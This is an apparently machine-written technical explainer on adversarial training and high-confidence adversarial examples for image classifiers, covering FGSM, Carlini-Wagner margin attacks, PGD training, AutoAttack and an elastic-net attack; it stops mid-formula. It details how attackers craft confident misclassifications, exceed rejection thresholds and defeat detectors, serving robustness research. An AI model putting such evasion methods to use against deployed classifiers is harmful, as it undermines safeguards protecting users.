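# Adversarial Training and High-Confidence Adversarial Examples

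## Adversarial examples, perturbation limits and confidence

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm searches for small changes to the inputs that make the model fail, and the model then trains on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, and later applied it to game-playing programs and language models.

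Adversarial training is meant to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong, although the right answer has not changed. For example, a network might label a handwritten 7 with a faint grey speckle over it as a 3, though any person would still read it as a 7. Some adversarial examples barely cause an error, while high-confidence adversarial examples cause the model to assign a probability close to 100% to a wrong answer. These are a problem for anyone who hopes to use a model's confidence as a warning, because a system that declines to answer when it is unsure will not reject them.

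### Discovery

The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces similar attacks back to work on spam filters in 2004, with a precursor in 1988. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Battista Biggio and colleagues extended them to neural networks, using gradients to build the inputs. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which the model's output changes as each pixel changes, so an attacker can use it to find changes that cause a mistake. Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong class, and coined the name "adversarial examples". Biggio's group pushed the classifier's score as far as it would go to get examples of maximum confidence, so high-confidence examples date from the start of the modern field. More surprisingly, Szegedy's group also found that an example built against one network often fooled others, even those with a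 different design or training data.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained adversarial examples using a simple weighted sum. Consider a unit that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel shifts by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, all the shifts increase the sum. The total increase is ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. The effect therefore grows with the size of the image, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.05 and a shift of 0.1, the sum increases by 3.9. Random noise of the same size changes the sum much less because its effects mostly cancel out.

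Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. They tested it with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. A network that normally misclassified about 1% of digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

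They then trained on such examples, weighting ordinary digits and digits altered to fool the current network equally in the loss. The error rate under attack fell to 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples. Adversarial training therefore worked, at least against the attack used in training. But when the adversarially trained network did err, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

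### What the attacker may do

A claim that a model resists attack means little unless the attack is specified. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that every proposed defence include a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a fourth item, the computing effort an attack requires.

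The goal may be any wrong answer at all (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong class (a targeted attack). The capability is usually a perturbation budget, written ε: the altered input must lie within distance ε of the original. Distance needs a norm, a rule for turning many pixel changes into one number, and three of them recur in this field. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes. On a 784-pixel grey image they rank the same alterations quite differently:

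| Alteration | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 pixels by 0.3 each | 0.3 | 3.0 | 30 |
| All 784 pixels by 0.1 each | 0.1 | 2.8 | 78.4 |

Only the last of these perturbations satisfies an L∞ limit of 0.1, although it has by far the largest L1 norm. A model trained to resist small changes across the whole input has not been trained to resist large changes in a few places.

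None of the norms captures what people see as similar. Carlini and colleagues concede that perturbation budgets are a narrow model of real attackers, who may rotate a picture or rewrite a malicious program from scratch. They defend the budgets as exact enough to test, and argue that a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. That seems right, and it also means that withstanding attacks within a budget is a modest result.

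Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated perturbation budget. Finding the worst-case perturbation is usually intractable, so a published robust accuracy reflects the best attack tried, and a better attack can only lower it. The one-step fast gradient sign method is especially prone to overstating robustness. Carlini and colleagues point out that a network can learn to make its gradients uninformative near the training images, which defeats a one-step attack without removing the adversarial examples. Later work therefore relies on attacks that take many small steps, chiefly projected gradient descent (PGD).

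A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most query it. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the white-box case, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a small, replaceable secret is public. They also insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. An attacker without access to the model can still mount a transfer attack by building the example against a substitute model and then using it on the real target.

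Results from different threat models are not directly comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of systems such as robots, warns against comparing success rates across threat models.

### From logits to confidence

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

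pₜ = e^(Zₜ) / Σᵢ e^(Zᵢ)

The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, so it does not necessarily match how often the model is right.

Suppose there are ten classes, and a wrong class t leads every other class by at least m logits. Dividing top and bottom by e^(Zₜ) leaves 1 in the numerator, and in the denominator 1 plus nine terms, none larger than e^(−m). So

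pₜ ≥ 1 / (1 + 9e^(−m))

With ten classes, a lead of m = 0.1 guarantees the top class a probability of only about 11%, barely above the 10% of a ten-way tie, while a lead of m = 5 guarantees about 94%. The probability is at this minimum when all nine other classes are exactly m behind. If one class is m behind and the rest are much further behind, the probability is close to 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which is 52% for a lead of 0.1 and 99% for a lead of 5. The minimum falls as the number of classes grows, and with a thousand classes a lead of 5 guarantees only 13%.

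An adversarial example can fully succeed in making the model's top answer wrong even when the model gives that answer a probability of only 11%.

### An attack with a margin

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, devised an attack in which the lead is a dial. The attacker picks a wrong class t and searches for the altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

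where

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The left-hand term is the squared L2 norm of the change. Inside f, the inner maximum is the largest logit among the classes other than t, and subtracting t's logit gives that class's lead over t. So f is positive when another class leads, zero at a tie, and negative when t leads, but it cannot fall below −κ. Once t leads by κ, a larger lead no longer lowers f, and the search can reduce the total only by moving the image closer to the original. The search therefore ends at the closest image it can find in which t's logit exceeds every other class's by at least κ.

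The constant c balances the two terms, and the attack finds it by binary search. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used the attack to get past ten published detectors. They explain that the label never changes if c is too small, because the distance term dominates, and that the image ends up far from the original if c is too large. They also explain that f uses logits rather than probabilities because the probability of the wrong class is almost flat near the original image. For one objective built on the network's final output, the 2016 paper reports an average gradient of about one millionth there, compared with one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single c works well at both points.

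With κ = 0, the attack returns an image just over the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. Raising κ moves the result away from the boundary and into the interior of the wrong class. It also moves the result farther from the original image, because every image in which t leads by at least 5 logits is also one in which t leads by at least 0.1. The nearest image with the larger lead therefore cannot be closer than the nearest image with the smaller lead.

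Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an original image to its adversarial counterpart, for a thousand test images on each of two data sets, and found that the logit of the target class rises almost linearly along it. The probability of that class therefore follows an S-shaped curve, flat at first and steep near the decision boundary. If this trend continues slightly past the boundary, raising the target class from barely the top prediction to 94% confidence takes only enough extra perturbation to shift the logits by a few units.

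In *DNNShield*, Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) use one photograph to show how the adversarial change grows with confidence, which they measure as the number of standard deviations by which the top logit exceeds the mean logit. At a confidence of 4.18, the adversarial image differs very little from the original. At 12, the change is larger but still invisible to the naked eye, and above 12 it grows sharply. They describe the image at 4.18 as lying in a narrow region of the wrong class, where a little random noise in the model can restore the correct classification, and the image at 12 as lying too far inside the wrong class for the same noise to change the result.

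The confidence setting is not comparable across networks, however. Carlini and Wagner studied a defence called defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. The absolute values of the distilled network's logits summed to 482 on average, against 5.8 for an ordinary network. When the top logit leads the next by 5, the softmax gives a probability of at least 94% in both networks, but in the distilled network an input with that lead is very close to the decision boundary.

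### Why an attacker wants confidence

One reason to make high-confidence adversarial examples is that they transfer better to other networks. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, attacked one, and tested the resulting images on the other. The success rate climbed steadily as κ, the required logit margin, rose from 0 to 20, where it levelled off near 100%. When the second network used defensive distillation, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. At κ = 10 the first network already gives the wrong class a probability above 99.9%, so its probabilities for that image and one at κ = 20 are nearly the same, yet the second image is more likely to fool another network. The attack minimises distance without capping it, so images that transfer better are also more heavily altered.

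*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), a paper on generated adversarial images, derives a lower bound on the share of other models that an image will fool. The bound is 1 − 2K/γ², or zero if that is negative, where γ is the margin of the target class and K bounds the average discrepancy between models. With K = 0.02, a margin of 0.2 gives a bound of zero and a margin of 0.5 gives 84%. The bound never decreases as the margin grows. The actual share can be higher than the bound, and the guarantee depends on the models being similar.

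Adversarial examples often do not transfer between models. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports on image changes that ruin the ability of a model's confidence to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, the changes lowered the attacked model's score by 0.44 to 0.76, but the same images lowered other models' scores by at most 0.05. The attack targeted this separation rather than a wrong class with a margin, so it does not contradict the MNIST result, but it does suggest that transfer should not be assumed. *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me* (2026), a study of audio classifiers, notes that transformers typically give much higher confidence scores than convolutional networks, and that a signal with a high score on one model may keep its class on another but score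 near the level of noise.

*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports that attacks designed to transfer between networks often add clear visual features of the target class. If every network classifies an altered 7 as a 9 because it has gained the loop of a 9, the image may now show a 9, in which case the networks are correct.

Attackers also want high confidence to get past selective classification, in which a model rejects any input on which its confidence falls below a threshold. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) sets the threshold so that the model rejects at most 1% of the ordinary inputs it would have classified correctly. An attacker who knows the threshold τ can use the softmax formula to calculate how large a margin is enough. With ten classes, a lead of ln(9τ/(1 − τ)) logits always suffices, which comes to 4.4 for a threshold of 90% and 6.8 for 99%. Both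 are far below the margin of 20 needed for reliable transfer on MNIST. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes an addition to a software library of attacks, concludes that the attacker should keep the more confident of two adversarial examples and spend computing time on the inputs that have not yet cleared the threshold.

### Three meanings of success

When someone reports that a high-confidence adversarial example "succeeded" against an adversarially trained model, the word can cover three different claims.

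Saying that an attack broke a defence may mean that the attack fooled the model while staying within the perturbation limit used in training, so the defence failed at what it was trained to do. Carlini and colleagues hold that if a defence is claimed to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5, only an adversarial example within 1.5 counts as breaking it.

An attack said to defeat a defence may have fooled the model from outside the defence's perturbation budget, with a larger change or one that is small under a different norm. Carlini and colleagues call such work important and useful because it can show that a defence has little practical value, but they do not call it a break. They cite a 2017 attack by Sharma and Chen as an example. How much such an attack proves depends on whether the altered input is still clearly recognisable as its original class.

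"High-confidence" may also mean that the model's confidence in the wrong answer exceeded a rejection threshold. The perturbation budget doesn't determine this, since an image well inside the budget can be misclassified with 11% confidence and rejected, while one far outside it can be misclassified with 99% confidence and accepted. The claim requires a specific threshold, set on ordinary inputs, and a confidence score from the target model itself. A large κ on a substitute model doesn't establish that the target model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

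The 2014 experiment on adversarial training supports only the claim about the perturbation limit. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network failed on 17.9% of digits altered by up to 0.25 per pixel, the amount used in its training. That figure doesn't measure how the network would have done against changes of up to 0.35 per pixel or large changes to a few pixels. The network's average confidence on these errors was 81.4%, so a threshold rejecting predictions below 90% confidence could have stopped all of them or let nearly nine in ten through.

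## The MIT networks of 2017: training on the worst perturbation found

Goodfellow and colleagues trained and tested their 2014 network on digits altered in a single gradient step. In 2017 a group at MIT trained two networks, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs, against many-step attacks. Their method became the standard form of adversarial training, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of alternatives that need less computation, still treats it as the standard.

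### Why training on one-step attacks failed

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tried one-step training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They used a variant of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) that takes one step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. At a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, the trained network classified 74.5% of the altered photographs correctly, close to its 77.6% on unaltered ones. An ordinary network classified 27.2% of the altered photographs correctly. When the attack took several small steps towards the same class, the trained network's accuracy fell to 3.0%, hardly better than the ordinary network's 1.8%.

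A network trained on FGSM itself classified 76.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, but 88.7% of those that FGSM had altered by up to 8. Kurakin and colleagues traced this unexpected gain in accuracy to the FGSM formula, which uses the gradient of the loss for the true label. The pattern that FGSM adds therefore depends on the label, and a single step is so predictable that the network can learn to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it. They called this label leaking. It disappeared when the attack did not use the true label, and also when it took many steps, presumably because the resulting patterns are more varied. The digit network of 2014 also leaked labels, 79 out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3, but nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors.

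Even without leaked labels, one-step training can fail to make a network robust, because the network can instead learn the uninformative gradients that Carlini and colleagues warned of. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a flexible enough network can bring its training loss close to zero either way. They found signs that networks do learn such gradients, since one-step perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks produced images that even undefended networks classified easily.

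In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues at MIT (2017) tested FGSM training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network trained on FGSM images with a budget of 8/255 correctly classified 90.3% of unaltered test images, 95.1% of FGSM images, and 0.0% of images altered by a seven-step attack. An ordinary network of the same design classified 4.1% of the seven-step images correctly. They add that FGSM is a reasonable training attack when the budget is small, because the loss is then often close to linear across the allowed region, so one step ends up near where many steps would.

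### The objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss on unaltered examples. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each example with the highest loss an attacker could cause:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, L the loss and S the set of allowed perturbations. In their experiments S contains every δ whose L∞ norm is at most ε, so each pixel value may change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others. E is the average over the distribution that the images come from. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the worst allowed perturbation for one image and the current network. The outer minimisation is the defender's problem of choosing parameters that keep the average loss low even under the worst perturbations. Problems of this form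 go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied them from 1939.

This objective does not specify a particular attack. FGSM, many-step attacks and attacks not yet invented are all ways of searching for the same inner maximum. If that maximum is low for an image, every attack that stays within S fails on it.

The loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It keeps rising as p falls, even after the network's answer has become wrong. A barely misclassified image with p = 0.45 has a loss of 0.8, while one with p = 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. An attacker who maximises this loss will therefore push an image past the decision boundary and as far into a wrong class as the budget permits. This makes the examples used in training more like high-confidence adversarial examples than ones that barely change the answer.

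### One training step

In practice the algorithm works on a small batch of images at a time. For each image it first picks a random point within the budget. From there it runs projected gradient descent (PGD), repeating the update

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The part inside the brackets is an FGSM step with a small step size α, which moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns the image to the allowed region. For the L∞ norm, this only requires moving any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value.

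The CIFAR-10 network was trained with ε = 8, a step size of α = 2 and seven steps, on the 0-to-255 scale. Take a pixel with an original value of 100, which may range from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 105. If the gradient is positive twice, the pixel goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If the gradient then changes sign because the other pixels have moved, the pixel goes back to 106. FGSM cannot make this correction, since it uses only the gradient at its starting point. The digit network used ε = 0.3, a step size of 0.01 and 40 steps, on a scale from 0 to 1.

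After the last PGD step, the algorithm holds the altered image fixed, keeps the correct label, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and moves the parameters a small step against it, as in ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues had given ordinary and altered digits equal weight in the loss, but Mądry and colleagues trained on the altered images alone. They ran PGD only once per image in each pass through the data, because the next pass would start from a new random point anyway.

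The main drawback is the extra computation. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation with seven steps and about 41 times as much with 40.

### Danskin's theorem

The parameter update treats the perturbation as a constant, even though the worst perturbation depends on the parameters and will change when they do. Mądry and colleagues justify this with a theorem that John Danskin published in 1967. For a single image, write g(θ, δ) for the loss and φ(θ) for its maximum over δ in S. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, that g has a gradient in θ which varies continuously with θ and δ, and that a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum. Then

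∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

The gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient at the worst-case image. Without the theorem, a training algorithm would have to compute how the attack changes as the parameters change.

Neural networks do not meet these conditions. Their units typically output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so the loss has kinks where its gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks occupy a negligible part of the space and that training will never land exactly on one. PGD also finds only a local maximum, but they argue that this is still the true maximum over some smaller region S′, so the update at least lowers the loss at that perturbation. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem that allows kinks but still requires an optimal perturbation, and warns that a suboptimal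 one can produce a zero gradient, which leaves the parameters stuck.

A more serious problem arises when several perturbations tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that the gradient at any one of them, unless it is zero, gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023) that the corollary is false. Suppose, for example, that the loss is θ·δ, with a single parameter θ and δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives a loss of zero, so all of them tie. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the update makes θ negative, which raises |θ| however small the step. Mądry and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and assumed that it falls in the opposite direction, but at a kink it can rise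 in both directions.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) warns that an update that makes a model less sensitive to one adversarial example may leave it more sensitive to others built from the same input. Latorre and colleagues proposed combining several perturbations to find a better update direction, and on CIFAR-10 their method gained robustness faster early in training. But PGD training did better on networks with the usual components, and they concede that current theory cannot explain why. The case for the MIT method is therefore mostly empirical. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise says that the theorem does not strictly apply, but that the training seems to work against the kind of perturbation it uses.

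### How close PGD comes to the worst case

Nobody can compute the true inner maximum for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues looked for signs that PGD was missing perturbations with higher loss. They took five test images from each data set and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points, continuing until the loss stopped rising. For any given image and network, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the losses were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

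The runs found different perturbations. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the directions to them were nearly perpendicular. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. This suggests that the loss has many separate peaks of nearly equal height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

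This is good evidence, but it has gaps. Ten images are not many, and the paper acknowledges that even 100,000 random starts could miss a rare, much higher peak. Small differences in height can matter too, because a slightly higher loss can turn a right answer into a wrong one when an image lies close to the decision boundary. On the digit network, 40-step PGD from one random start left 93.2% of test images correctly classified. Using 20 starts per image lowered this to 90.4%, which is 280 more errors on the 10,000 test images.

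### Network capacity

Adversarial training also requires a larger network than ordinary training. A simple boundary may separate two groups of images but still cut through the boxes of radius ε around each image. The boundary has to bend to avoid all the boxes, and a small network may be unable to represent such a boundary.

Mądry and colleagues tested this on digits, starting with a tiny network whose two convolutional layers had 2 and 4 filters and repeatedly doubling its size. Small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate. As the networks grew, the loss on PGD images fell. Kurakin and colleagues had already found on ImageNet that robustness to one-step attacks improved with network size. They had also tried training on images from many-step attacks, but it didn't help, and they suspected that much larger networks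 might be necessary.

On CIFAR-10, the MIT group compared a standard residual network with one ten times as wide, both trained against PGD. With the extra width, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

### Results

The table gives the share of test images that the final networks classified correctly, with CIFAR-10 figures for the wide network.

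| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, same number of steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD tried | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| Carlini and Wagner's loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner's loss, κ = 50 | 93.9% | not reported |
| PGD images made on an independently trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

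With ordinary training, the digit network had a clean accuracy of 99.2% but classified only 6.4% of FGSM images correctly, and the wide CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 95.2% on clean images and 3.5% under 20-step PGD. Adversarial training raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD to 45.8% but lowered its clean accuracy by 7.9 points. The digit network's clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

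Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". The network misclassified more than half of the test images under perturbations that most people would barely notice. The researchers released the code and invited others to attack both networks.

### A demand for high confidence inside the budget

One of their tests bears directly on high-confidence adversarial examples. They took Carlini and Wagner's loss function, which falls as the correct class's lead shrinks, and minimised it with PGD within the usual perturbation budget of 0.3. They ran the attack once in standard form and once with the confidence margin κ set to 50, so that the search would continue until a wrong class led by 50 logits. The digit network's accuracy was 94.0% in the first case and 93.9% in the second. Plain PGD, also with 40 steps and a single start, reduced accuracy slightly more, to 93.2%.

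It makes sense that the margin did not help. Any image on which a wrong class leads by 50 logits is already an error, so a perfect search for confident errors could never find more errors than a perfect search for errors of any kind. The two searches also work the same way until the network's answer changes, because up to that point Carlini and Wagner's function equals the lead that the wrong class still has to make up, whatever the value of κ. By the time κ takes effect, the network is wrong and the test has counted a success. The difference of 0.1 points is about ten images, which random starting points could easily explain.

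Carlini and Wagner's original attack could reach a larger margin by changing the image more, but an attack with a fixed limit on the size of the change cannot exceed that limit to do so. Aiming for a larger margin may still help the images transfer slightly better. On images made with an independently trained copy, the digit network's accuracy was 97.0% when the attack used the standard loss and 96.4% when it used κ = 50.

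The result is evidence that aiming for high-confidence errors does not help an attacker break the network within its perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues did not report how confident the network was in its errors, so the 6.1% of images it misclassified at κ = 50 might include many that would pass a 90% confidence threshold, or very few. Later in 2017, Sharma and Chen tested a different claim by attacking the digit network with perturbations that exceeded the budget.

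### What a low training loss guarantees

If the true worst-case loss is low, few images can have adversarial examples within the budget, and even fewer can have high-confidence ones. Suppose the worst-case loss averaged 0.1 over all images. When a network gets an image wrong, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. At most 0.1/0.69 of the images, or about 14%, could then have an adversarial example. An error made with 90% confidence leaves at most 10% for the correct class, so its loss is at least 2.3. At most 4.3% of images could have an adversarial example that causes such an error, and at most 2.2% could have one that causes an error at 99% confidence.

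The training loss is computed at the perturbations the attack found, so it can be far below this worst-case loss if the attack is weak. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong and Rice (2020) revived one-step training by adding a random starting point, and reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in six minutes. They also identified a failure they named catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses its robustness to many-step attacks during training.

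Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked this collapse in a CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data, while the network still resisted FGSM. Over 100 batches during the collapse, accuracy under PGD dropped from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the parameters in a straight line from a running average of their recent values, which was still robust, to the collapsed values. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along this line, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Testing with only three PGD steps also failed to reveal the collapse, giving a robust accuracy of 86%.

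A strong attack during training greatly reduces this danger, but the loss is still measured only on the training images, so a network can fit those and do worse on new ones. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) measures this difference as the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set. The loss also covers only perturbations within the chosen budget. Mądry and colleagues found that the digit network's accuracy dropped sharply once PGD could change pixels by slightly more than 0.3.

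*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also objects that training on a substitute loss such as cross-entropy does not directly target the quantity of interest, the number of misclassified images. The altered image with the highest loss may even be one that the network classifies correctly. Suppose that one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 19% and the other nine classes with 9% each. The network is right, and the loss is 1.66. Another perturbation gives the correct class 45% and a single wrong class 55%. The network is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that perfectly maximised the loss would therefore return the first image and miss the error.

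With ten classes, if the budget allows any error made with more than 90% confidence, the image with the highest loss is also an error, despite this mismatch. The most probable of ten classes has a probability of at least 10%, so a correctly classified image has a loss of at most ln 10, or about 2.3. An error made with more than 90% confidence leaves less than 10% for the true class, so its loss is higher.

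### The obfuscated-gradients study

Many defences proposed around the same time looked at least as good as the MIT networks, but most failed within months. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the study's term for defences that leave attackers without a useful gradient to follow, but the adversarial examples still existed.

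Some defences first passed the image through a step with no proper gradient, such as rounding pixel values. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran that step as normal but substituted a smooth approximation when they computed gradients. For defences that altered the image at random before classifying it, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. For defences that ran long chains of computation, in which gradients vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem in other variables or approximated the gradient. Their attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

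The attacks by Athalye and colleagues left the MIT network with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (8/255, rounded), which did not contradict the original claims. They concluded that adversarial training does not obfuscate gradients, though they noted that training on L∞ perturbations gives only limited protection under other norms. One defence that they did break had added a special pixel encoding to adversarial training and claimed 80% accuracy. Under their attack it kept 30%, less than the MIT network had without the encoding. They attributed this to the attack used in training, which had been too weak to prepare the network for theirs.

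High confidence mattered in one of the nine cases. A detector that identifies adversarial examples by their distance from neighbouring inputs missed high-confidence ones, even when the attacker ignored the detector when building them.

The study also lists signs that a defence is hiding its gradients: one-step attacks do better than many-step attacks, attacks without access to the model do better than attacks with it, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, and an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.

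### AutoAttack

Defenders continued to overstate robustness, often because they had run PGD with poor settings. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed test with no settings to tune. AutoAttack runs four attacks on every image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They start with large steps of 2ε to explore the allowed region. At fixed checkpoints, they halve the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then resume from the best image so far.

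The first version maximises the cross-entropy. This can fail because the probabilities may be almost flat near the original image, which is why Carlini and Wagner worked with logits. If the logits are very large, computer arithmetic may even round the gradient to zero. Multiplying every logit by 100 therefore changes none of the network's answers but can leave the attack with no gradient to follow.

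The second version therefore uses a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both by 100, so the ratio doesn't change. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and tries nine wrong classes in turn. On one CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy version of the attack and 41.16% under the version with the ratio.

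The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, and succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes, using only the network's output scores and no gradients. It can query the network up to 5,000 times per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that involve no randomness. For all but one, it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The MIT networks lost little accuracy compared with their results under the strongest PGD attacks of 2017. The CIFAR-10 network fell from 45.8% to 44.04%, and the digit network from 89.3% to 88.50%. Several later defences that had claimed better results were clearly weaker than the MIT network, and the strongest defences overall were variations on its training method.

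The digit network shows one of the warning signs from 2018. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, lowered its accuracy to 88.56% on its own, while both gradient-based PGD versions lowered it only to 90.57%. Mądry and colleagues had earlier found that the network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs zero for any pixel below a certain brightness, so small changes to a dark pixel have no effect. This protects the network, but it also leaves no gradient for PGD to follow at those pixels. That may be why random search did better, although the two-point difference is far too small for hidden gradients to explain most of the network's robustness.

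AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test rather than a final one. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites an attack that outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended models.

AutoAttack counts any error as a success, whatever the network's confidence. Its FAB attack returns images on or very near the decision boundary, where a wrong class barely leads and a confidence threshold would often reject the image. The 56% of test images that the CIFAR-10 network got wrong under AutoAttack could therefore include many high-confidence errors or only a few.

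## High-confidence images that fooled the MIT digit network

The MIT group held a public competition to attack its digit network, in which no pixel could change by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit. They built images that undefended networks misclassified by a wide margin, then tested them on the MIT network. At the best setting, the MIT network classified 98.5% of the images as the wrong class that Sharma and Chen had picked in advance.

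### The elastic-net attack

The attack comes from Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*. It adds an L1 penalty to Carlini and Wagner's objective. Given an original image x₀ and a wrong class t, the attacker searches for the image x that minimises

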